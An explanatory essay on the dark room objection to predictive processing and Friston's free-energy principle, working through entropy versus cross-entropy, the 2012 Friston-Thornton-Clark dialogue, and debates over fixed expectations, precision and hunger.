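# The dark room problem: why an agent that minimizes surprise does not settle for the dullest surroundings

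## The objection and the quantities it turns on

The dark room problem is an objection to predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. According to these theories, the brain's main task is to predict its sensory input and reduce the error of its predictions. The brain perceives and learns by revising wrong predictions, and acts by moving the body to make predictions come true. The most ambitious of these theories is the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that any system that persists, from a bacterium to a person, acts as if it minimizes free energy, a mathematical upper bound on surprise. Its account of action, called active inference, does not treat reward as a separate quantity. On this account, a thirsty person reaches for a glass because the brain predicts the feel of the glass and the taste of water, and the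 arm moves until the prediction comes true.

Critics reply that a creature with no aim except to avoid surprise should find a place where nothing happens and stay there. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, sets the objection out as an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Everything an agent does, it does to minimize surprise.
2. An unchanging place, without light, sound or company, offers the least surprise.
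3. So the agent should go to such a place and stay.
4. Animals do no such thing, and an animal that did would starve and leave no offspring.

According to the objection, something other than minimizing surprise must therefore drive action. Fink and Zednik (2017), in *Meeting in the Dark Room*, describe the ideal refuge as evenly heated, silent and dark, and its ideal occupant as one who predicts that nothing will change. They contrast this refuge with the places where people actually spend time, such as noisy clubs and busy market streets, where predictions constantly fail.

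A defender has to reject one of the first two steps. Rejecting the first means adding another source of action, such as a mechanism that learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without needing a model of the world. Sims grants that this solves the dark room problem immediately, but doubts that many predictive-processing theorists will want it, since the theory was attractive because it explained both perception and action with one mechanism. Most defenders therefore attack the second step, and whether they succeed depends on what "surprise" means.

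### Surprise, models and free energy

In information theory, surprise measures how improbable an observation is. If an agent's model gives an observation *o* the probability p(o), then

surprise = −ln p(o).

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An observation the agent was certain of has a surprise of 0 nats, one with probability 1/2 has 0.69, and one with probability 1/20 has 3.00. Surprise in this sense differs from the feeling of being startled. In an example Sims borrows from the philosopher Andy Clark, the audience at a magic show gasps when an elephant appears on stage, even though such things are fairly probable there.

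The probabilities come from a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden causes *s* and to the observations that each cause produces:

p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s).

Suppose an agent in a meadow thinks the bushes are equally likely to be in fruit or bare, and expects to find food with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Averaging over the two cases, it expects food with probability 0.6, so finding food has a surprise of 0.51 nats.

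Two causes are easy to add up. A real animal faces far too many, and Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, conclude that it cannot compute its surprise at all. It can compute free energy. Let q(s) stand for the agent's current estimate of the hidden causes. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the standard formula in two equivalent forms:

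F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − (average of ln p(o | s) under q).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so the first form shows that free energy is never less than surprise. The second form contains only quantities available to the agent.

Suppose the agent in the meadow finds food but still thinks fruit and bare bushes are equally likely. Its free energy is then 0.65 nats. Given the food, the correct estimate is three to one in favor of fruit. When the agent adopts that estimate, its free energy falls to 0.51 nats, which is the surprise itself. Changing its beliefs again can't lower free energy any further, so the agent has to act to get a different observation. The dark room becomes attractive at this point because acting lets the agent influence what it will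 observe.

### A room and a meadow

Over a stretch of time the average matters more than any one observation, and there are two averages that are easy to confuse. Write f(o) for how often a place really yields an observation. Entropy is the average surprise of observations judged by their own true frequencies:

H(f) = −Σ f(o) ln f(o).

It is zero where the same thing always happens. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the same observations judged by some other distribution, such as the agent's expectations:

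H(f, p) = −Σ f(o) ln p(o).

Cross-entropy exceeds entropy by exactly the relative entropy between the two distributions. (Terminology varies here: the glossary in Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel's paper lists "cross-entropy" as another name for relative entropy.)

In a simple example, a dark room always yields "dark", while a meadow yields food 50% of the time, grass 30% and rain 20%. The agent has fixed expectations of its own.

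| | Food | Grass | Rain | Dark | Entropy (nats) | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Meadow | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Agent's expectations | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | | |

An agent that minimizes entropy chooses the dark room, where entropy is 0 nats, over the meadow, where it is 1.03. An agent that minimizes cross-entropy leaves the room, because each moment of darkness carries 3.00 nats of surprise and the meadow averages 1.13. The second step of the objection is therefore true of entropy but, for this agent, false of cross-entropy. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) call the dark room problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". They write that most agents would find confinement in a dark room highly surprising, however predictable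 the sensory input.

The agent's expectations are doing unusual work in this reply. They are no forecast of what the room or the meadow will yield; the agent in the table expects food more often than the meadow supplies it. They function as a preference distribution, the probabilities an active-inference agent gives to the outcomes it is meant to reach. Schwartenbeck and colleagues write it as p(o | m), where *m* is the agent, and they define the utility of an outcome as its logarithm:

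u(o) = ln p(o | m).

Desired outcomes are thus probable, and undesired outcomes are surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) explains that, for an agent without preferences, free energy reaches its minimum when the agent's beliefs fit the world. If the agent has preferences, the world must also match those preferences.

Both sides accept the arithmetic. The rest of the argument is about where the agent's expectations come from and why they stay fixed. Suppose the agent in the table sits in the dark and learns from it, so that its expectation of darkness rises and the other three shrink in proportion. Once the probability of "dark" reaches about 0.25, the room is as good as the meadow, and above that it is better. Fink and Zednik raise this problem for replies that treat the expectation of change and exploration as one more prediction in the brain. If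 the agent can revise that prediction, or lower its confidence in it, staying and adjusting works as well as leaving. The theory would then explain an animal that stayed in the room as well as one that left. They think the reply is stronger if some of the expectations are built into the body, since an animal cannot revise its anatomy the way it revises a belief.

Friston and his two co-authors had already built an agent whose expectations stayed fixed. They simulated a world in which all motion dies away without action or outside forces, much like a dark room. The agent's generative model, however, was a Lorenz attractor, a system that never settles or repeats itself, so the agent expected to keep moving along the attractor's looping path. It did, and when the researchers pushed it off course, its actions cancelled the push. When they switched off action, the same pushes sent it wandering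 around the resting point.

Precision, the confidence given to a prediction or an error signal, kept the agent moving. The researchers set it so high that the expected deviation from the predicted motion was only 0.00034. The agent therefore could not account for its stillness by revising its prediction and had to produce the motion itself. This shows that an agent that minimizes free energy can keep moving in a world where it would otherwise come to rest. It doesn't explain where a living animal's expectations come from, because the researchers wrote the agent's expectations in.

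### The worry before it had a name

Similar worries predate predictive processing. In a footnote, Sims points to Sigmund Freud, who in 1895 adopted Gustav Fechner's idea that the mind works to keep "quantity", roughly nervous excitation, to a minimum. Freud then had to add a "reality principle" to deal with very similar difficulties. Sims also cites Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), according to which the mathematician David Mumford recognized the problem as early as 1992.

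The dark room had appeared in print by 2009, in a paper by Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, and their derivation shows why it came up. An organism can exist only within a narrow range of states, as a fish can exist only in water. Organisms that persist therefore stay mostly within a few of the states they might occupy, so the distribution of their states has low entropy. An organism does not sense its states directly, but if its senses track them well, low entropy in its sensory signals ensures low entropy in its states. Over a long life, the share of time an organism spends with a signal equals that signal's probability, so the entropy of the signals equals the organism's long-run average surprise. An organism that must keep this entropy low therefore seems to have good reason to seek a dark room, where its signals would vary little.

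The paper reports that friends and colleagues invariably drew that conclusion. The authors partly accepted it, writing that heading for a dark room and staying there "is a nice description of going to bed". But they replied that nobody can stay there indefinitely, because the world has no permanent resting points and the sleeper eventually enters surprising states such as dehydration or low blood sugar.

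This explains why a person gets up to drink, but not why someone who has eaten and drunk gets up to look out of the window. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made much the same complaint under *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*. The commenter could easily imagine a world where everyone wants to stay in bed and grudgingly does what survival requires, but that world is very different from the one we observe. Another commenter thought it sounded like depression, which leaves the behavior of people who are not depressed unexplained. A reply elsewhere in the thread, which the table above illustrates, was that surprise in Friston's sense is always surprise under a generative model, and that confusing it with the self-information of the raw sensory data "makes the whole thing fall apart".

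If so much depends on the model, it matters where the model comes from. Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, raised this question in a short comment in 2010, and Friston answered point by point in *Some free energy puzzles resolved*. Thornton complained that the framework has no principle for deciding which environmental causes a brain represents. Friston replied that the form of the generative model and its prior probabilities determine the range of causes, and that one could regard natural selection as optimizing the model's form over evolutionary time. Thornton also doubted that free energy added anything, since minimizing surprise seemed to provide the whole explanation. Friston answered that an agent can measure its free energy but not its surprise.

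The second answer resolves the point it addresses. The first moves Thornton's question back a step, from the range of causes to the model and from the model to evolution, but gives no way to tell in advance which model evolution will have produced. Two years later, Friston and Thornton resumed the argument in a dialogue with Clark, where they call it the "Dark-Room Problem".

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises the objection again in a recent book. Lundh (2026) quotes it in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of the same title by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. Godfrey-Smith argues that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible. In his view, such a life has little appeal and is a biological dead end, which shows that perception and action also serve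 purposes other than reducing surprise.

Lundh thinks the criticism fails because surprise is relative to a model, and human models include a preference for light. This is right as a defense of the mathematics, but Lundh questions the step it depends on, which redescribes what an organism values as a belief that preferred states are likely to occur. Bacteria approach nutrients, for example, but Lundh doubts that anything so simple has beliefs about likelihood. Godfrey-Smith's remark can be rephrased to raise a related problem. If the "more to life" is now part of the organism's expectations, we still need to explain how it got there.

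### Three problems under one heading

Sims concludes that the dark room stands for a cluster of difficulties, which a reply can solve separately, and gives each a name.

The negative problem is why an agent that minimizes surprise does not avoid stimulation altogether. It assumes that any stimulus is at least slightly surprising because it changes the agent's state from what it was a moment before. This assumption fails once surprise depends on a model. An agent that expects food and grass is surprised by their absence. The distinction between entropy and cross-entropy is enough to answer this part of the objection.

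The positive problem is to explain play, exploration and opportunism. An animal that seeks only what it expects would seem to stick to its habits. Sims quotes three cases from neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. Should the first amphibian out of the water have dived back in? Would a wolf that meets a sudden glut of deer eat only its usual amount? Should someone who has been poor all her life refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth is an improbable state for her? In each case what is valuable differs from what is probable, and that difference is hard to express in a theory that uses one number for both.

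Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas the world should be made to match a desire. If predictions replace desires, it is unclear what remains of this distinction.

Comparing the room with the meadow leaves much of the positive problem unsolved. Suppose there is also a larder that yields food and nothing else. For the agent in the table, the larder's cross-entropy is 0.51 nats, compared with 1.13 for the meadow. An agent that minimizes cross-entropy will therefore leave the dark room, pass the meadow and stay in the larder, which is also monotonous.

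Schwartenbeck and colleagues have an answer to this. They rank policies, that is, sequences of actions, by how closely the likely outcomes match the desired ones, and the score splits into two parts:

value = H(f) + Σ f(o) u(o).

The first part is the entropy of the outcomes, which now raises a policy's score. The second is expected utility, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The meadow scores −0.10, the larder −0.51 and the dark room −3.00, so the agent chooses the meadow. When an agent likes several outcomes about equally, the entropy term dominates and the agent tries to visit them all. The authors suggest that this may be why people care more about variety when they buy a chocolate bar than when they buy a car.

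The score produces variety, but only as much as the preferences contain. To account for curiosity about how the world works, later versions of active inference use expected free energy, a score that also counts the information a policy would yield. Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat avoiding dull places and seeking new ones as separate questions. Fink and Zednik think the two should be answered together, since a general account of why animals explore would also explain why they leave the dark.

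The triviality problem is the suspicion that all of these answers are untestable. We can explain the behavior of the wolf and the amphibian by assuming that evolution gave them whatever expectations that behavior requires. But under the same formula that predicts the agent in the table will leave the dark room, an agent that expects darkness with probability 0.9 will enter it. If the theorist may choose the expectations after watching the animal, the claim that it minimizes surprise is compatible with anything the animal does.

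Sims reports the defenders' reply that the link between biological function and natural selection can look just as circular, yet almost nobody denies that natural selection is an empirical theory. They add that a general principle can be useful by guiding narrower hypotheses about particular mechanisms. Klein objects that a tautology may give someone a reason to believe that something happens but does not explain why it happens. On Klein's view, the free-energy principle escapes the dark room only by becoming a highly idealized model, literally false of the world in the way a frictionless plane is. The comparison with natural selection helps the defenders only if we can find out what an animal expects without inferring it from the animal's behavior.

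## The 2012 exchange: whether a dark room is surprising depends on its occupant

In the dialogue *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark mainly debate how an agent gets its expectations. They borrowed the format from the physicist Arthur Eddington, who opened a book on relativity with a conversation about what it means to measure a length. Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher. All three see some truth in the idea that agents adapt by reducing surprise, but they disagree about how much it explains.

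### Thornton's dilemma

Thornton imagines going to a football match and finding the players running around the edge of the pitch. A sensible spectator might decide that this is an athletics meeting. But how surprising the running is depends on whether the spectator judges its probability by what happens in football or in athletics. Minimizing surprise therefore presupposes an interpretation, so using it to explain how the spectator arrived at one would be circular.

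One way out is for the agent to attend only to raw sensory data, without interpreting them, and take each datum's probability to be its frequency. Frequencies are only counts, so this removes the circularity. But surprise then falls whenever the data become more uniform, so the agent does best by blocking its senses or moving to the least stimulating place it can find. Thornton arrives at the dark room by this argument.

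The alternative is to let the agent interpret the world in any way. It can then expect darkness to be improbable, and so it will leave the room. But the claim that agents reduce surprise then begins to look true by definition, which is the triviality problem again. Thornton asks Friston whether the theory needs a further principle to avoid this choice.

Friston answers that it does not. The spectator can switch from football to athletics because he already has a model of both. He learned the two concepts, and he could do so because evolution produced a creature that lives long enough to learn. Friston describes switching, learning and evolution as minimizing free energy over a moment, a lifetime and many generations, respectively. An agent can also compare different models of the same sensations and keep the one under which they are least surprising, which in his view removes the circularity.

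### The entropy of the room and the surprise of the occupant

Friston answers the dark room problem by distinguishing H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, from H(s | m), their average surprise under the agent's model, *m*. A dark room minimizes H(s), but the free-energy principle concerns H(s | m). Someone who arrives at a football ground and finds it empty receives very little varied stimulation, but is surprised until they find an explanation, such as having come a day early.

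Read literally, H(s | m) is the entropy of the distribution p(s | m), which measures how varied the agent's own expectations are and stays the same wherever the agent is. But an agent leaves a room, as in the comparison with the meadow, because of cross-entropy, which also depends on the sensations the room supplies. The two quantities are equal when sensations arrive as often as the model predicts. Friston assumes that this holds for living things in the long run, and *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, a more technical statement of the theory, accordingly treats long-term average surprise as a conditional entropy. The assumption is reasonable for a rabbit that spends its days eating, sheltering and sleeping, but it fails in the case the dark room problem is about, such as a rabbit that someone has just shut in a cellar. Friston's distinction works for that rabbit only if H(s | m) means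 cross-entropy.

Friston uses caves as evidence that the occupant matters. If animals minimized H(s), any animal that could reach a cave should move in. But if they minimize surprise under a model, a cave should suit only animals whose bodies and brains are fitted to it. Friston points out that some animals, called troglophiles, have evolved to find their way around in the dark. A cave is as dark for a troglophile as for a lost hiker, so the difference in how they respond must lie in the animal. Friston concludes that a dark room offers low surprise if and only if evolution or development has prepared the agent to predict and inhabit it.

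The example refutes the assumption that darkness suits everyone. It is weaker support for the free-energy principle, because any theory of adaptation would lead us to expect cave animals in caves. An inhabited cave also differs somewhat from the room in the thought experiment. Troglophiles have to navigate, and Clark specifies that a species that does best by staying in the dark would need a dark place rich in nutrients.

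Friston also needs to explain why most animals are not like this. He appeals to a theorem from cybernetics by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. On this view, an agent that keeps surprise low becomes a model of its surroundings. Most surroundings keep changing, so most agents come to expect to keep moving from one state to another, and an unchanging place violates that expectation.

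### Four cameras at a football match

Thornton replies that everything now depends on *m*, and that the theory does not specify how to choose it. He imagines four camera robots, or "cambots", built to film football from good angles. All four minimize surprise. Each receives an image with a blob of pink pixels in the top right corner, and they differ only in how they calculate the probability of what they see.

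| Robot | What determines the probabilities | Surprise at the blob | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | Light falling on three-dimensional objects | Intermediate: pink is possible but unlikely in a stadium | Moves about to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | The statistics of the image itself | Very low: an image made only of blobs is the least surprising kind | Nothing |
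| MIN3 | Local texture, judged from neighboring pixels | High: plain pink without texture is improbable | Explores at random until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
| MIN4 | Events in the world as people understand them, including the rules of football | Extremely high: the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch | Flees in search of somewhere more predictable |

None of them films the match. MIN2 comes as close as a camera can to sitting in the dark, and MIN3 finds a back room that has a pattern in it but that it has no reason to leave. Even MIN4, whose model most resembles a person's, moves away from the one thing every broadcaster would want to show. Thornton adds that the list could continue indefinitely. Until someone settles how agents assign probabilities, almost any behavior can count as reducing surprise.

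Clark, who shares some of Thornton's worry, thinks this argument goes too far. If the robots have to survive and reproduce, selection will eliminate those whose probabilities lead them into barriers. The choice of *m*, which looks free, is then highly constrained. Friston agrees. Every measure of surprise rests on assumptions about the world, and some of these are built into the body. The wavelengths to which an eye responds, for instance, reflect an assumption about the available light. There may be infinitely many possible cambots, but according to Friston only one has the lowest average free energy, and evolution or a cambot designer would select it.

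A designer, however, would choose robots for their recordings. MIN2 registers very little surprise but films nothing useful, so a designer who scraps it is selecting for the quality of the film rather than for low surprise. Friston could answer that a scrapped robot has failed to keep its free energy low for long. But MIN2's probabilities concern only the statistics of images, so nothing in its model makes being scrapped improbable.

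### Who fixes the niche and the time span

Clark raises a similar point, which he introduces with "This is the part I still do not get." He grants that one cambot will have the lowest average free energy in a given niche over a given period. But someone has to specify what job the cambots are competing at and over what period to average, and he can find nothing in the theory that determines either.

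Friston thinks the time span needs no separate treatment, because an agent that minimizes free energy at every moment also minimizes the average. This is true only if the current choice doesn't make later options worse, as staying in bed until dehydration sets in does. Friston's answer to such cases is that evolution gives agents prior beliefs that define what is surprising, so that reducing surprise from moment to moment also prevents later harm. An agent without a suitable evolutionary history would then have no reason to consider the long term.

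Friston also claims that the principle prescribes a unique optimal agent for each environment. He argues that a full description of an environment is itself a generative model, and that no other model has lower free energy there. The mathematics supports him up to a point, since cross-entropy is lowest when the expected frequencies equal the true ones. But by the same reasoning, the ideal inhabitant of a dark room is an agent that expects darkness. If it is certain of darkness, its average surprise is zero, which no inhabitant of a varied place can match. If selection compared only these averages, it would favor this agent over any inhabitant of a varied place, and the dark room problem would return.

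This agent is ruled out because it would starve, unless it could feed in the dark room as a troglophile does. Friston can count starvation as surprising only if the agent already has expectations about its own body. Schwartenbeck and colleagues think natural selection supplies such expectations as innate prior beliefs, which can include an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. This is plausible, but it means that selection favors models for how well they serve the body's needs as well as how well they fit the statistics of the surroundings.

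Clark also doubts that an environment has one optimal inhabitant. Many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way, and all of them avoid fatal states for a time. He is not sure what "optimal" could mean here. Friston replies that one could rank the woodland's animals by average surprise if one could measure their sensations, and that those which stayed within a narrow range of states only briefly would rank lower. Such a ranking would depend heavily on what each animal can sense. A woodlouse has fewer kinds of sensory signal that can vary than an owl does, so it might rank higher without being better adapted.

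Thornton then returns to Eddington and asks how one agent can be best for everyone if surprise depends on the observer's model, as length depends on how one measures it. Friston answers that because surprise depends on the observer, it becomes a property of the observer, so one can look for the observer with the least surprise. The claim is consistent, but it doesn't help with the woodland, where the animals differ in what they observe as well as in how well they predict it.

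Six years later, *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, by Friston and four co-authors, made the niche harder still to use as a fixed standard. It starts from the fact that animals alter the places they live in. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of their soil, and people who cut the corner of a park wear a path that attracts others. In the paper's simulations, an agent learns a route to a set location, and in some runs the ground changes as the agent crosses it. Where the two settle depends on how readily each changes. A rigid agent reshapes a compliant world, while a malleable agent in a rigid world learns. The lowest free energy is therefore a property of the agent and environment together, and it need not occur where the agent is best adapted to a given environment. If an animal helps to make its niche, the niche cannot by itself determine which animal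 should live there. Sims also lists specifying the niche among the difficulties for narrower versions of predictive processing.

Clark himself thinks that selection works under the constraint of minimizing free energy, but alongside many accidents of history. People grow up in surroundings that earlier generations designed, and those surroundings shape what they learn to expect. He considers it an empirical question how much of a human mind follows directly from the free-energy principle and how much from such accidents.

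### Models that are not maps

Friston's optimal inhabitant is the one whose model best matches its environment. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference, a legacy of cognitivism?*, argue that the apparent paradox comes mainly from this demand for accuracy. They trace the demand to a long-standing belief, typical of cognitivism, that agents should encode accurate models of the world. Cognitivism is the view that minds work by computing with internal representations of the world. Baltieri and Buckley define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it did nothing but minimize a weighted sum of its prediction errors.

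Baltieri and Buckley's commentary from the same year, *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, gives the reasoning. In older theories of perception, a good model describes incoming data accurately. If accuracy is also the agent's goal, the agent should go wherever the data are easiest to describe. In active inference the model guides action instead, and adaptive behavior appears when the model predicts rewarding states, even if the agent's surroundings would not otherwise supply them. They conclude that a generative model should relate sensation to movement in ways that serve the agent's ends, and need not represent the world accurately.

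Two years earlier, in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, Baltieri and Buckley (2017) had simulated an agent of this kind, a two-wheeled vehicle with two light sensors. Its model contained only the expectation that each wheel turns at a speed set by the brightness at the opposite sensor. The model had no map, no position for the lamp and no preferred level of light. When the right sensor reads brighter, the vehicle expects its left wheel to turn faster. The motors then speed up that wheel, which turns the vehicle toward the light. Free energy reached its minimum in under 0.1 seconds, although the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the lamp. Being far from the lamp never surprised it, and it got there just by matching its wheel speeds to its sensor readings.

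The vehicle reached the light only when its model assigned much lower precision, or confidence, to sensed wheel speed than to the expected link between light and movement. When Baltieri and Buckley reversed the weighting, the vehicle's predictions shifted to match the sensed speed, and it hardly moved. They call the result pathological and compare it to akinesia, the loss of voluntary movement.

The vehicle shows that an agent can act adaptively without an accurate model, which is what their diagnosis requires. But it would be a poor example of how to leave a dark room. The model's equations predict still wheels when the sensors register no light, so in complete darkness the vehicle would stay put, apart from any jitter caused by sensor noise. An inaccurate model gets an agent out of the dark only if it is inaccurate in the right way, and the researchers chose this model's inaccuracy.

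The diagnosis supports Friston's claim that expectations can differ from what a room supplies, but it counts against his claim that the best agent is the one whose model fits its environment most closely. *Variational inference in agents, with connections to control theory and cognitive (neuro)science* (Baltieri, 2021) places models on a spectrum from those that reconstruct a copy of the world to those that merely control it. Baltieri supports the second kind by quoting Ashby, co-author of the theorem Friston relies on, who remarked that in a changing world "the collection of truth is futile, for it will not keep."

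At the end of the dialogue by Friston and colleagues, Clark accepts that low variety is not the same as low surprise, and that the dark room does not attract creatures like us. He says we must then explain how we became creatures like us. Friston believes the mathematics already implies the answer, but Clark doesn't find this obvious. Friston compares the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not on its own describe the path of a planet. Lundh concludes that researchers must work out case by case what an organism minimizes. To predict whether an animal will leave a dark room, they need to know what it expects, just as an astronomer needs a planet's position and velocity to calculate its orbit.

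## The hungry occupant: predictions of food and water that do not yield to evidence

Hunger seems the easiest case in which to say what an animal expects. A person who spends a day in the dark room will get hungry and go to look for food. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem*, a short article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (May 2020), reject this as a solution because it doesn't explain why minimizing surprise should make the person leave. Growing hunger is one of the most predictable things about the room. They quote Klein, who imagines lying there with eyes shut and finds the course of the hunger easy to forecast: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die."

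Two groups of defenders replied in the same journal, and Sun and Firestone then answered both. The psychologist Sander Van de Cruys wrote one letter with Friston and Clark. The neuroscientist Anil Seth wrote the other, *Curious Inferences*, with Millidge and two other colleagues. It endorses the first letter's account of hunger and adds that leaving the room can reduce error in the long run by teaching the agent about the world. A starving person goes to a familiar kitchen to eat rather than to learn, so the account of hunger has to work without that addition.

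*Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?*, a post on the Brains blog, says of hunger and loneliness what Friston and his co-authors said of dehydration, that people do not expect such states in the long run. Klein's occupant, however, expects to be hungry by evening. The two claims are compatible because they use "expect" in different senses. Suppose the occupant forecasts hunger by evening with probability 0.99, while evolution has supplied an expectation of being hungry only 5% of the time. Hunger then has a surprise of 0.01 nats under the forecast and 3.00 nats under the innate expectation. The defenders need the innate expectation to drive action. But both expectations are predictions in the same brain, so the defenders also have to explain why the accurate one does not drive action instead.

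### Eating or revising

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that some predictions are much harder to change than others. For example, the brain keeps predicting adequate levels of glucose throughout a famine. Defenders call such predictions optimistic because they concern states that are good for the animal, and stubborn because contrary evidence does little to change them. When blood sugar falls, signals from inside the body no longer match the prediction, and this mismatch is an error.

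The person can remove the error by eating. They can also remove it by revising the prediction and expecting to be hungry, which, as Sun and Firestone point out, may well be easier than finding food or water. Precision decides between the two. In a simple example, the brain predicts that the stomach is at 8 on a scale of fullness from 0 to 10, while the stomach signals 2. The brain settles on the estimate *m* that makes the following error as small as possible:

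error = ½ P (m − 8)² + ½ S (m − 2)².

P is the precision of the prediction and S the precision of the signal. (The full formula for free energy has further terms, which depend only on the precisions.) With S fixed at 1, a confident prediction and a weak one give these results:

| Precision of the prediction | Best estimate of fullness | Error left after revising the estimate | Error left after eating until the signal is 8 |
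|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.4 | 16.2 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0 |

If a hungry person's prediction of food is weak, revising the estimate removes nearly all the error that eating would remove. A confident prediction leaves most of the error in place until the person eats, so it keeps an agent from learning to prefer the dark room.

Van de Cruys and colleagues apply the idea of optimism beyond bodily needs. They cite placebo research in which a confident expectation of relief changes pain responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters manipulate the subjects' confidence. They also mention that clinical depression seems to go with both greater realism and weaker motivation, which would make sense if motivation depends on some unwarranted confidence. The placebo research supports the claim that confidence controls how much an expectation affects the body. Its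 support for the claim about motivation is less clear, because a patient's pain can fade without the patient doing anything. In depression, weak motivation could just as well come first and lead people to expect little.

This confidence also needs a source. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum observe in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* that some simulations just assume a favorable environment. In one such simulation, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel first showed the agent the correct sequence of movements while it could not intervene. When they then let it act, it reproduced what it had learned to expect. Evolution would have to supply a hungry animal's expectations, as this training supplied the agent's.

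### From a prediction to a movement

A hungry person who keeps predicting food must still move to get it. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the brain predicts the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the hand were already at the glass. The mismatch between these and the actual signals triggers reflex arcs, the nerve circuits behind ordinary reflexes, which contract the muscles until the signals match.

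This works only if the brain briefly discounts the evidence that the hand has not moved. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) gives the example of raising a leg. The feeling of the leg on the floor is an error that would interfere with the prediction of a raised leg, so the brain lowers the precision of that feeling until the movement is under way. This is called sensory attenuation. Baltieri and Buckley's two-wheeled vehicle hardly moved when its sensed wheel speed had high precision, as one would expect of an agent without attenuation.

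Van de Cruys and colleagues think this special link between bodily predictions and reflexes largely solves the puzzle of when to act and when to revise a prediction. The link explains why a prediction about the hand ends in a movement of the hand, but not how a hungry agent's expectation of adequate glucose becomes a prediction of walking to the kitchen. They add in their letter that expectations about when to act and when to revise are themselves part of the generative model. This places the answer somewhere in the model but doesn't explain how the model gets from glucose to walking.

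Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, raise a difficulty that the table above illustrates. The person with the confident prediction has a nearly empty stomach, yet estimates its fullness at 7.4. The precision that makes this person eat also makes them believe they are almost full. Yon and colleagues describe precision as zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. A prediction that works as a desire therefore cannot also work as a belief that responds to evidence. Likewise, one state cannot represent both that a person's hand is at their side and that they would like it to be holding a mug. Klein makes a similar point in a footnote. On most versions of the theory, people perceive whatever their best current hypothesis predicts. Taken literally, this means they would move toward a goal by hallucinating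 that they had reached it, which Klein calls absurd.

People who reach for something also keep track of the hand and correct its path when something disturbs it, which is hard to do if the brain is attenuating sensory evidence about the hand. A defender can reply that one level of the brain attenuates the evidence while another uses it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they think that at least one level must. They cite clinical cases. People with an addiction can feel compelled to take a drug they expect no pleasure from, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are hard to explain if a single kind of state both forecasts what will happen and motivates action.

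Klein's other complaint is about time. *Predictive Processing* (Klein, 2020), an archived but unpublished letter on the exchange, starts from the idea that only errors travel up the brain's hierarchy. This saves capacity, since the brain need not transmit what it has already predicted. But Donald MacKay, an early theorist of cybernetics, noted in 1956 that the less information an error signal carries, the more rounds of guessing the system needs.

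Klein imagines opening the front door and seeing an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the brain's guess is wrong, the brain has to keep guessing, like someone offering a fussy toddler kiwi, then toast, then Vegemite, and hearing "no" each time. If the signal instead gives the complete difference between the guess and the elephant, it carries as much information as a description of the elephant, so the brain could have sent the description without guessing first. A signal that gives only the size of the mistake would fit many different corrections, so the brain still needs several guesses, and someone facing a lion doesn't have time for them. In a passage Klein quotes, Conant and Ashby, whose theorem Friston relies on, call control by error a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation".

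The argument is weaker in the dark room than on the savanna, because hunger builds over hours and leaves time for many corrections. Van de Cruys and colleagues also describe the body's expectations as allostatic, meaning that they help the body prepare for needs before they become acute. Klein allows that error signals are worth their drawbacks for some tasks, such as fine motor control and learning from unexpected rewards. The trade-off instead casts doubt on the claim that one mechanism is good enough for everything a brain does. Klein also wrote in the earlier paper that real systems could embody motivation in many ways, all consistent with an idealized principle such as Friston's.

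### Unsafe water and the hunger strike

Predictions of food and water that evidence cannot change get a hungry or thirsty person out of the room, but they become a problem when eating or drinking is a bad idea. To see why, we need to specify the prediction. Sun and Firestone consider "I won't die of thirst", which is too general to guide action. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" is specific enough, but if no evidence can revise it, a thirsty person can only remove the prediction error by drinking.

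Suppose this person learns that the water is unsafe. Most people would stop drinking it, apparently by revising the prediction that was supposed to be fixed. Klein develops this argument in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). The title refers to David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. As Junker and colleagues reconstruct the argument, predictions have to be unrevisable to explain why people act, but revisable to explain how they learn that something is no longer worth doing.

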